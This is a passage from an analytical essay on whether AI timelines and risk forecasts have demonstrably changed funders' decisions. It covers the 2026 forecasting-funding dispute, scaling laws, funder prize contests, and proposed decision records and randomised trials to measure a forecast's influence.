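Timelines questions resolve sooner, though each one is still weak evidence. Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave 50% or more. An explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. Neither result would settle which of them to consult about the 2030s. An outcome is stronger evidence when a forecaster thought it very unlikely. The AI Futures Project's August model gave the acceleration less than a 4% chance, so that outcome would favour a rival model that had given it 20%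 by at least 5 to 1. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so it isn't completely certain that the acceleration happened.

LEAP deals with some hard-to-judge questions by asking panellists to predict what the panel will later say. This guarantees an answer, but the panel can be wrong, and readers can mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report it presented in *Introducing LEAP* after titotal and others pointed out this confusion in one of the questions.

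### Warnings that people act on

In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, but in the same post they urge the companies to pause. If the companies listen, a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably not arrive in 2027, and a careless reader in 2028 will count the forecast as a failure, even though it might have been the most valuable one the group ever made.

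A pause would technically void the forecast, because its condition would not have been met. That is fair to the forecasters but gives them an easy excuse. If companies slowed down because they ran short of money or chips, a forecaster whose date had passed could still claim that the warning caused the slowdown.

Leaving out the void forecasts also distorts the record. If a group issues ten warnings and companies act on the four most convincing ones, an evaluator can score only the other six. The group's accuracy would then be measured only on warnings that changed no decisions, and it would probably look too low because the best-supported warnings would be missing.

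Conversely, a forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds up that progress. The forecast will then look accurate, but anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast will wish nobody had published it.

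## Why is there so little evidence?

If a warning changes events, its accuracy may never be scored fairly, but there should still be evidence of the decisions it changed. In spring 2026, forecasters and donors argued in public about why so few people could cite such evidence.

### The 2026 dispute over funding forecasting

In late April 2026, Marcus Abramovitch, a successful prediction-market trader, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He argued that work on other causes had produced concrete results, such as hens out of cages, people saved from malaria, and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed. He saw very little sign that forecasts had demonstrably improved any important decisions.

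The total is uncertain. Abramovitch wrote that the Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to organisations' decisions, had received millions. The centre replied that it had not, and he accepted the correction. *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*, a response published within days, put Coefficient Giving's share at about $50 million over nearly a decade. The funder's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, well above the yearly average that estimate implies.

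Most of this money paid for forecasting websites, tournaments, software and research on methods, and only a small part went to timelines models and risk models. When Lifland asked in the LessWrong discussion of the post what the criticism covered, Abramovitch said he mostly meant forecasts that pool many people's judgments. He also included *AI 2027*, and expected its predictions to fail even if they were given twice as long to come true. Still, a forecasting website's failure to help ministers would be only indirect evidence about the usefulness of Cotra's model.

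Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts had informed important decisions, including those on benchmarks and company safety policies described earlier, but that he could not share most of the details. He also thought critics should compare his institute with think tanks and data publishers such as Epoch AI. Their influence is also diffuse, and most attempts to measure it had disappointed him.

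Both men have interests in the outcome. Rosenberg's job depends on the kind of funding he was defending, as he disclosed and Abramovitch pointed out. Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and has won a five-figure sum betting real money, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. His criticism is more credible because it goes against that interest, although he had been making it for about three years and had a position to defend.

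Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and look at the private cases. He also replied that measuring a think tank's influence was difficult but not impossible, and that Rosenberg could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely the forecasts had made it. Abramovitch seems to be right. The comparison with think tanks explains why Rosenberg can't easily prove his case, but it doesn't give a donor a reason to prefer forecasting to other research with the same problem.

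Another critic objected that influence isn't the same as improvement, and that forecasters simply assumed their influence was good. Rosenberg agreed that evidence of influence was not enough. He had already written that the impact of forecasting research was far from what he had long hoped for, and that he was unsure whether it would have enough in future. So the two men disagree more about what donors should conclude from the public evidence than about the evidence itself.

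Asked for a concrete example, one commenter said that prediction markets on nuclear war had helped to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, and to decide how many emergency supplies to buy. This is a rare case of instrumental use with an explicit break-even probability. Abramovitch said the example didn't change his mind. Someone else pointed out that such markets probably understate the risk, because a winning bet on nuclear war is worth little if the war destroys the economy.

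If each real improvement had, say, a 5% chance of becoming public, the lack of other examples would be strong evidence against widespread benefits but weak evidence against a few. If forecasts had improved ten decisions, there would be a 60% chance that we knew of none of them. With a hundred, that chance would be under 1%.

A few successes could be enough to justify the spending. Abramovitch's benchmark is about $5,000 to save a child's life, so $100 million could have saved roughly 20,000 children. A commenter replied with an estimate that making wars between states 0.1% less likely would be worth about $1 billion a year, and thought forecasting probably achieved this. But nobody can check the 0.1% figure, and Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a very small percentage by a very large number.

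Coefficient Giving had already closed its Forecasting Fund by the time of the dispute. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools announced the closure on 25 February 2026, and the fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gives no reason and still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programmes, so the closure doesn't show that it judged forecasting a failure. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, about a small research group that built tools for quantitative forecasts, notes that the two large funds interested in such work both closed fairly quickly. The other, the FTX Future Fund, closed because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, which had nothing to do with whether forecasting works.

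### What could hide a real effect?

The usual excuses don't explain missing evidence of change and missing evidence of improvement equally well.

Delay is a good explanation for the lack of evidence that forecasting models improve decisions. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has itself funded forecasting, thought that far too little time had passed to know whether the work had been useful. Funders also get much less feedback on preventing an AI catastrophe than on preventing malaria, because malaria deaths fall gradually, while a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. But delay can't explain the lack of evidence that the models change decisions, because a funder knows right away when a model moves a grant from one project to another.

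Confidentiality could hide changes at AI companies and in governments. The Swift Centre's executive director reported advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy and working with leading AI companies, but couldn't give specifics. But the public would hear the same thing if the advice had changed nothing. An earlier comment on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program: forecasting* called the publicly visible impact of the platforms the funder supported underwhelming, and doubted that private influence made up for it.

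Confidentiality also doesn't explain well why there is so little evidence from philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and has explained several of its largest decisions. It employed the people who built two of the best-known models, and it had little reason to hide a success. Yet in its published explanations, it attributes shorter AI timelines to AI progress and staff judgment, and it never attributes a change in grants to a model.

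A simpler explanation is that hardly anybody recorded what they would have done without the forecasts. Forecasts could therefore have changed or improved decisions at any kind of organisation without leaving evidence. Eva Vivalt, an economist who works on a platform for forecasting the results of social science studies, knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts affect decisions in practice, and was preparing one. If nobody has run such a test, the lack of positive results is very weak evidence that forecasts don't help.

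It is a little surprising that this group kept no such records. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already write down probabilities for what their grants will achieve, so adding a sentence about what they would otherwise have decided would have taken almost no effort. Perhaps they never thought of it. Funders may also have used the models mainly to understand AI, without expecting any particular grant to depend on them.

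### Grants without scoring criteria

The way funders assess grants makes a forecast's effect harder to see. In June 2025, the former Center for AI Policy employee who had complained about the neglect of advocacy examined five large funders of AI safety: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. The ex-employee concluded that they judged most AI governance applications informally, without written criteria that gave each consideration a set number of points. The funders saw a draft and offered corrections, but the ex-employee said none of them affected this conclusion.

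All five funders had declined to fund the Center, so the account comes from a disappointed applicant, and it relies heavily on rejection letters, which can be much vaguer than a funder's private notes. Some of the funders did use numbers or lists. Open Philanthropy published considerations such as an applicant's track record and the cost-effectiveness of the budget, but weighed them "holistically". Assessors at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average was high enough, but they didn't have to break their scores into parts.

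When an assessor gives a project a single overall score, the records don't show whether a forecast influenced it. An assessor who had Cotra's median in mind and one who had never heard of it could leave the same records. Informal assessment can therefore hide a real effect, and it doesn't require assessors to consider the forecast at all. If a funder instead gave separate scores for what a project would achieve if transformative AI arrived by 2030 and if it arrived later, anyone could put in a different probability and see which grants would fall below the funding threshold.

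A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund proposed a common unit, the "micro-doom", equal to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A grant that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms. The manager later decided that estimating correctly was too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment.

Even with such a unit, a risk model might not have changed many grants. A project that removes a thousandth of the total risk averts 50 micro-dooms if the risk is 5% and 200 if it is 20%. But if every project removes a fixed fraction of the risk, raising the estimate from 5% to 20% quadruples all the scores and leaves the projects in the same order. The model would then affect how much money AI receives compared with other causes, but not which AI projects receive it.

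### Diffuse influence, reach and urgency

Forecasting work could have a lot of influence that is hard to trace to particular decisions. Lifland, who helped build the model, told Abramovitch that he was more excited about work like *AI 2027* than about pooled forecasts, because its main value came from things like new frameworks rather than specific numbers. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to find many grants that changed because a median did. But this would only show that the research as a whole was useful, not that its numbers were. A scenario without a simulation might have taught readers the same concepts, and the time spent on the simulation would then need another justification.

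The people who produce forecasts also have little incentive to check whether their forecasts changed decisions. Rosenberg said his institute used prominent citations to assess its impact and had targets for increasing them. Citations are easy to count, but symbolic use raises the count as much as instrumental use does. Forecasters also compete on accuracy. A group can therefore be accurate and prominently cited without finding out what its clients did with the forecasts.

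If a group chooses its questions to attract attention, that would explain why evidence is missing. It also gives some reason to suspect that the effects are small, because the group will spend less time on the narrow questions that a particular official needs answered.

Urgency can have the same two effects, because people in a hurry have less time to record their reasons or consult an elaborate model. A funder who thinks transformative AI is two years away may reasonably prefer to make new grants rather than study old ones. The Transformative AI Fund promises early-stage funding that is fast and tolerant of failure, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, and many assessors at its predecessor fitted the work around other jobs. But urgency is a weak excuse for the lack of evidence from the years just after 2020, when Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was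 still decades away and Open Philanthropy had enough time to check whether her model was helping.

### Why forecasts may never reach the decision

The Swift Centre's executive director, a former senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury, said that if an official puts a raw percentage into advice for a minister, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. If the percentage does get through, the minister probably won't know what to do with it. Some of the ministers the director had worked with couldn't read a graph properly.

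The director thought that forecasters also answered questions nobody had asked. Senior officials often didn't know which risks to look at, so a precise probability for one well-defined event didn't help them much. They found it more useful to learn that two colleagues in the same meeting had estimates 40 percentage points apart, a difference that words like "likely" can hide. A timelines model can help by showing which assumption people disagree about, but the benefit comes from comparing estimates, which might not require a model.

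The director's organisation sells this kind of practical help and has struggled to get grants for it, so the director would benefit if donors accepted the conclusion that they should fund less research and more implementation. But the account of how advice reaches ministers comes from direct experience, and it is more believable because it is unflattering to the director's own field. It also fits the reception of *AI 2027*, which Vance read as a story. Officials who would have removed a probability distribution may let a story through.

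The founder of two companies that run internal prediction markets described a similar problem in business. Over 20 years the companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. Clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, particularly when acting on them meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder said none had cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. A supplier has an obvious reason to say so, but this is still evidence that good forecasts often change nothing, which confidentiality and poor records can't explain.

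It is less clear how well these experiences apply to AI funders and companies, whose leaders are usually more comfortable with numbers. Rosenberg thinks they are unusually interested in forecasting. However, the Swift Centre's director had seen effective altruism organisations neglect structured forecasting in their own grants and internal decisions. If organisations this interested in forecasting rarely act on forecasts, we should expect busy ministers to do so even less often.

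In other cases, the forecast reaches the right person but the decision is the same under a wide range of timelines. Coefficient Giving told applicants that forecasts should be "action-guiding". Its counterexample was a candidate's chance of winning an election moving from 45% to 60%, which has no clear policy implications for most people even though the election matters. Similarly, a later median forecast for transformative AI often doesn't change the decision of a funder who would support the same research anyway, and better records would only confirm that the decision stayed the same.

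A forecast can be more useful when it bears directly on a choice between known options, as in an example from animal welfare. One commenter argued that Open Philanthropy's research into how hard it is to produce meat from cultured cells had plausibly led donors to use millions of dollars better, because they had a good alternative in campaigns against cages. But another commenter doubted that the research had moved people's beliefs in the right direction.

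### Scaling laws give faster feedback

AI developers use one kind of quantitative forecast for which the evidence is much better. A scaling law is a formula that developers fit to small training runs and use to predict the result of a large one. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computation used in training, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as computation rises, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The forecasters work for the company that chooses the training run, and they see the result within months.

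Three developers' papers show what this can and can't establish:

| Paper | Forecast | Result | Does it document a changed choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Chinchilla paper (2022) | A model of 40–70 billion parameters would make the best use of the computation spent on a 280-billion-parameter one | A 70-billion-parameter model performed better | Yes, and the earlier model shows the alternative |
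| OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) | The final loss, from runs using at most 1/10,000 of the computation | Very close to the forecast | No |
| Meta's Llama 3 paper (2024) | About 402 billion parameters would be best for the planned computation | Meta trained a model with 405 billion | It documents the choice, but not what Meta would have done otherwise |

The Chinchilla case comes closest to measuring how much a forecasting model improves a decision. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, most of them small, and concluded that model size and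 text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher. The training methods differed slightly, but most of the gain probably came from following the new forecast instead of the old approach.

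The same episode shows why using a forecast doesn't prove that it improved decisions. Developers had been putting most of their extra computation into larger models, as the 2020 scaling law recommended. An observer in 2021 could have found plenty of instrumental use, even though the advice was poor. DeepMind could show the error within two years because it could afford to train the alternative.

OpenAI argues that knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about safety and deployment, but its report doesn't describe any decision that depended on its own accurate forecast. So even forecasters who work inside a company and predict accurately may not document how their forecasts affect decisions. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, which matters because a safety team cares more about particular abilities than about average loss.

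Meta did explain how it chose the size of its largest model. Its researchers extrapolated from runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to a planned run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They also found that small departures from the best size would hardly affect performance, as with small departures from the best split between S and L.

These successes don't transfer directly to timelines models. Meta extrapolated across a less than 4,000-fold increase in computation, while the middle of Cotra's range was about a trillion times the computation used for GPT-3. A developer can also test a decision hundreds of times at small scale before making it at large scale, which a foundation preparing for transformative AI cannot do. And a company can use a scaling law to train a better model, but not to decide whether training that model is good for the world.

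Those differences make it much harder to show that a timelines model improved a decision, but recording the decision is no harder. Meta needed only a few sentences to state its forecast, its choice and the connection between them, and a foundation could do the same on the day it makes a grant.

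## What would a record kept in advance look like?

Several funders have written down parts of such a record. The FTX Future Fund, which has since closed, went furthest. In September 2022 it published its probabilities for three statements about AI, along with the values that would significantly change its thinking, and offered large prizes for work that moved its probabilities that far.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

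The statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as if computers could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Statement | Probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Someone develops AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
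| If someone develops AGI by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. An entry that moved a probability to one of the thresholds would earn $500,000. An entry that moved the first or third probability below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. The fund would judge the entries itself, but a panel of superforecasters would look for deserving entrants the fund had missed.

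The thresholds resemble break-even probabilities, and the fund named them before it saw the evidence. But it tied them to its thinking rather than to particular grants. If the first probability had fallen to 9%, outsiders would have known that something should change, but not which grants the fund should stop making. The probabilities were also Beckstead's own, and not necessarily his colleagues'.

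Beckstead partly based these probabilities on models. For timelines, he blended several intuitive approaches and cited work by Cotra and Davidson. For the risk from AGI, he found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable and said he would probably change his mind if someone persuaded him that the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises should be much higher or lower. Carlsmith's original total of 5% included a 65% chance that the relevant AI would be possible by 2070, so his risk given such AI was roughly 8%, just above the fund's lower threshold. By the same rough arithmetic, his later total of over 10% implies at least 15%, which was Beckstead's figure. Carlsmith's revision therefore covered most of the gap between the fund's current view and the threshold at which it would have significantly altered its thinking.

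FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the contest closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that it seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive the prizes. Nobody found out whether crossing a threshold would have changed how the fund spent its money. If the fund had survived, it would probably have had to make that decision by now, since several timelines models have since assigned a probability well over 50% to comparable milestones before 2043.

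Open Philanthropy (2022) responded by announcing a smaller contest of its own, so that people who had already started their entries would not have wasted the effort. In 2023 it offered $225,000 for six essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or the risk of catastrophe from it. Its staff judged the essays, and two-thirds of the marks depended on how far an essay changed their beliefs. It published the range of the judges' starting estimates, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

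The first range has the same endpoints as the Future Fund's thresholds, so staff at one funder already disagreed by an amount that would have significantly changed the other funder's thinking. If someone else made the grant decision, an essay could have moved one judge from 10% to 45% without changing a grant.

The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the six winners, most of whom were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy considered the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and also gave the institute $75,000 for it.

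When a reader asked how the funder had changed its mind as a result, Schukraft replied that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He gave no figures, and no one seems to have answered other readers' requests for specifics. Neither his announcement nor Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) mentions a grant that changed.

A small change can still be useful, because the funder learns that its views mostly survived the best objections it could buy. It could also mean that the judges were stubborn, and there is no way to tell which. Open Philanthropy had already collected the judges' starting estimates, so it only needed to ask again after each judge had read the finalists. One commenter wanted judges from outside the organisation, but Schukraft thought outsiders would find it harder to represent the funder's view. He was right if the aim was to measure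 influence on the funder, but someone else would have to check whether the funder's views had become more accurate.

Another contest in 2022 was smaller but closer to actual grants. Clearer Thinking's *$13,000 of prizes for changing our minds about who to fund* offered money for arguments that changed which of 28 finalists the organisation supported, or how much it gave them. It also rewarded the people who best predicted its choices on a prediction market. The market's forecast is an outside estimate of the default decision. If the market gives a project a 30% chance of funding, and the project gets the money after a new argument appears, an evaluator has some evidence that the argument mattered without relying on the funder's memory of its earlier intentions.

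### Forecasts for 18 grant proposals

A donor choosing between projects needs to know how much difference the money will make. In August 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch tried to estimate this for 18 open AI safety proposals. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes how its AI forecaster made three forecasts for each proposal, assuming the project received none, part or all of the amount requested. The 54 forecasts cost $57.

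For each proposal, the forecaster estimated the probability that, by the end of 2028, someone outside the project would do something costly and publicly documented that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch defined what would count for each project. The table shows six of the projects. The last column divides the amount by the gain in probability. The result is how much the outcome would have to be worth for the full donation to break even, assuming the donation had no other benefit.

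| Proposal and outcome | Full amount | Probability with no donation | With the full amount | Break-even value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US listed on its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $3.2 million |
| AI Safety Camp: safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $0.5 million |
| AI Futures Project: two official government settings use its new materials | $456,000 | 43% | 52% | $5.1 million |
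| Tarbell Center: two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | $5.7 million |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its method for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | $15.4 million |
| Timaeus: two outside safety organisations use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $19.6 million |

These forecasts are much more directly relevant to a funding decision than a median date for transformative AI. They are meant to isolate the effect of the donation, including the chance that other donors will step in if this one gives nothing. The success rate among funded projects would overstate that effect, because donors pick projects they expect to succeed. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's forecast probability by 15 points and the remaining $750,000 by only 16, so a donor might give the smaller amount and consider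 other projects for the rest.

The gains are also very hard to check. Each project will get only one level of funding, so nobody will see what the other two would have produced. Pooling the projects doesn't help much. According to the forecasts, about 5.9 of the 18 would succeed if the donor funded none of them and about 8.5 if the donor funded all of them, which would cost almost $16 million. If the outcomes are independent, luck alone would typically move the total by almost two in either direction.

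FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to another AI agent, Claude Code, with the same instructions. The agent and FutureSearch's own forecaster nearly agreed on one proposal, but for the GPAI Policy Lab the agent put the probability without a donation at 28% and the forecaster put it at 11%. That gap is larger than the whole effect of a $2.47 million donation. The agent had found that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel, a relevant fact the forecaster missed, but it had also accepted some of ControlAI's claims too readily. FutureSearch prefers its own forecaster, which it says beats other agents on thousands of questions, but the person who presented the exercise to donors disclosed working for FutureSearch.

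The exercise also left out the donors, so none of them recorded a planned list of grants before reading the forecasts or a final list afterwards. Without those lists, we won't be able to tell whether the forecasts led anyone to give money more wisely, even if all 18 prove well calibrated at the end of 2028.

### One entry in a decision record

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts connected with its decisions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reproduces the form that staff later used, which has columns for a probability, a prediction, a date, a score and comments. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions. Their average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

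The form covers what will happen after the grant, but not what the funder would have done without a model or what model output would change the funder's decision. The table adds fields for both. Its entry is hypothetical and uses the returns of projects S and L from the earlier example.

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Give $2 million to Project S or to Project L |
| Deadline | 1 March 2027 |
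| Default | Project L. The funder puts the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at 25% |
| Break-even probability | 36% |
| Model version | "Example Timelines Model 3.2", released on 15 January 2027. The funder will use the model's own output, not its authors' adjusted forecast |
| Output | 55% |
| Final choice | Project S |
| Reason | The funder gives the model and its own estimate about equal weight, and now puts the probability at 40% |
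| Expected result | 10.4 units of benefit from S, against 9.6 from L. There is a 70% chance that at least two AI companies adopt the security standard that S is developing by March 2029 |
| Review date | 1 March 2029 for the security standard, and 1 January 2031 for the forecast |

The funder fills in and dates the first five fields before opening the model's output. Otherwise the funder could see an output of 55% and then decide that its threshold had always been 36%. Naming the model version in advance also guards against picking a convenient date. A colleague who isn't responsible for the grant could keep the first half of the form until the decision is final.

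The record needs to list the model's output and the funder's revised probability separately, because few people will simply adopt a model's figure. In this entry the funder moves halfway toward the model's 55%, to 40%, which is only just above the break-even point. The expected gain from switching is therefore 0.8 units on a $2 million grant, compared with 4.1 if the funder had fully accepted the 55%. A reviewer who saw only the output and the final choice would greatly overestimate how much the funder expected to gain from using the model.

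When recording its reason, a funder can also note that the exact number hardly mattered. In spring 2025, GiveWell collected forecasts of how far the US would cut its spending on global health. The forecasters expected cuts of about half, with a range from 15% to 90%. GiveWell wrote that it put no substantial weight on any specific figure and mainly concluded that large cuts were plausible. Recording this is useful because it suggests that a forecast of 40% would have served GiveWell as well as one of 50%.

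Open Philanthropy's experience suggests it would be better to have someone other than the forecaster score each prediction, with a date for doing so in their calendar. By March 2022, 1,345 of its predictions were due for scoring, but staff had not yet scored 487 of them, mostly because they waited until a grant came up for renewal. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, which can lead to generous readings of ambiguous results.

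The review date should be late enough that the evidence should exist by then, even if this makes the funder wait longer. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that GiveWell made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had been resolved. Many of the others were not yet due, but some depended on analyses that GiveWell had not done in time. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but when April came it had too little new data to update the estimate.

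GiveWell has since begun to compare expected and later results for entire grants. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers two of them. GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination in Nigeria to prevent 4,300 deaths, and now estimates 7,900. It had expected part of a vitamin A grant to prevent 2,200 deaths, and now estimates 450. The later figures are still estimates, and GiveWell corrected an error in the first review within two weeks. But it could see which assumptions had been wrong, such as the cost per child and the rate of vitamin A deficiency. An AI safety funder can't count prevented catastrophes, so the hypothetical entry includes the adoption of a security standard.

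An evaluator could learn very little from one entry, but with fifty could check for signs that the model was informing decisions rather than just persuading people, such as moves in both directions. The record would be most informative about a model that makes a separate forecast for each grant, as FutureSearch's does, because a single forecast about 2030 can be tested only once, however many grants rely on it.

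A funder may also fill in the default carelessly because it knows it can decide again later. To discourage this, the funder could carry out the default in one in ten decisions, chosen at random, without opening the model's output. Staff would then have a reason to take every default seriously, and the funder would gradually build up a set of decisions made without the model.

### Letting chance decide who sees the output

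In a randomized trial, reviewers read each proposal and privately record a provisional decision. A random draw then determines whether they see the model's output before making a final decision. The model's effect on decisions is the share that change in the group that saw the output, minus the share that change in the group that didn't.

Such experiments are practical. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reviews randomised experiments that researchers have run inside the working review systems of journals, conferences and funding agencies.

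The group that doesn't see the model's output is necessary because people also change their minds for other reasons. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from computer science conferences, where reviewers can revise their scores after authors respond. Scores changed in 9.8% of reviews at one conference in 2016 and 13% at another in 2018. At the second, the changes probably affected the acceptance decisions for 6.6% of papers. So 10% is a reasonable guess for the share of funding decisions that would change without the model, although reviewers who get no new information might change fewer.

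Suppose the model raises that share to 20%. The number of proposals needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.20, so n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the model had no effect, the trial would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real rise from 10% to 20% 80% of the time.

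The number of proposals needed is sensitive to both percentages. If the model raised the share only to 15%, the trial would need about 680 proposals per group. Reviewers may also change their minds much more often than 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that in *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues showed scores from fictitious reviewers to people reviewing medical research proposals, and 47% of those people changed their own scores. Detecting a rise from 47% to 57% would take about 390 proposals per group.

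Few AI safety funders see 400 suitable proposals in a short period, but the number is not absurd. Clearer Thinking evaluated over 630 for a single grant programme in 2022. Several reviewers can also assess the same proposal. Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty to review 47 proposals, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019).

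A timelines model is harder to test this way than a model like FutureSearch's. A reviewer can see forecasts about individual projects for some proposals and not for others. But a reviewer who has learned that a model gives a 55% chance of transformative AI by 2030 can't forget it when the next proposal arrives. The trial would therefore have to randomize reviewers rather than proposals, and decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. With ten decisions per reviewer and a fairly weak correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need 45% more decisions, or 29 reviewers in each group. With a correlation of 0.2, it would need 56 reviewers in each group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in its 2025 round, so a single funder probably couldn't run this trial without hiring more reviewers.

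Recording a provisional decision might bias the result if people become attached to that decision. Liu and colleagues tested this with 108 researchers, who reviewed a fake paper. Some first scored it after seeing a frozen image that made its results look weak, then saw the correct animation and could revise their scores. Their revised scores were not significantly lower than those of researchers who had seen the correct version from the start. This is reassuring, but a grantmaker who has defended a provisional decision in front of colleagues may find it harder to change than an anonymous reviewer would, which is a good reason for reviewers to keep their provisional decisions private.

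### A polished document with no information

The trial described so far would show that the model changes decisions, but an uninformative model can do that too. The trial therefore needs another control group, whose reviewers see a document of the same length and design, with equally impressive charts, but with numbers that carry no information about the proposal.

Presentation alone can affect experts' judgments. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used ten reviews of machine learning papers and versions of them padded with repetition and filler, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. The researchers randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and raters also thought these reviews showed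 a somewhat better understanding of the paper.

For forecasts about individual projects, the organisers could make the uninformative documents by shuffling the real probabilities so that each project receives another project's. The overall set of probabilities would stay the same, but someone would have to rewrite the explanations to match the new figures. For a timelines model, the organisers could draw a date at random from a wide range.

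Reviewers who can't tell the documents apart will probably change about as many decisions in response to one as to the other, so the organisers have to compare how good the changes were.

They could do this by giving independent judges each proposal on which a reviewer changed their decision, along with the provisional and final decisions in random order. The judges would pick the better decision without knowing which came first or which document the reviewer had seen. Suppose they prefer the final decision 70% of the time when the reviewer saw the real output and 50% of the time when the reviewer saw the uninformative document. Detecting that difference requires about 90 changed decisions in each group. If reviewers change a fifth of their decisions, each group needs about 450 proposals, more than twice as many as are needed to test whether the model changes decisions at all.

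The judges would also make mistakes. In the study by Goldberg and colleagues, people who rated the same review disagreed about its quality 28–32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting them, so applicants shouldn't be judges. A judge who expects transformative AI by 2030 will also tend to approve of every move towards faster projects. It would help to wait two or three years and give the judges evidence of what the funded projects had achieved, though they would still have to guess what the rejected projects would have done with the money.

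Deliberately giving reviewers a useless document raises an ethical problem, because an applicant could lose a grant as a result. Before awarding any money, the organisers should therefore tell every reviewer which document they received, give them all the real output, and let them decide again. The organisers would analyse the decisions made before this debriefing. They could also warn reviewers at the start that some documents might be uninformative. That would be more honest than surprising them, but reviewers would probably trust all the documents less, and the trial would then underestimate how strongly the model influences people who haven't been warned.

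### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

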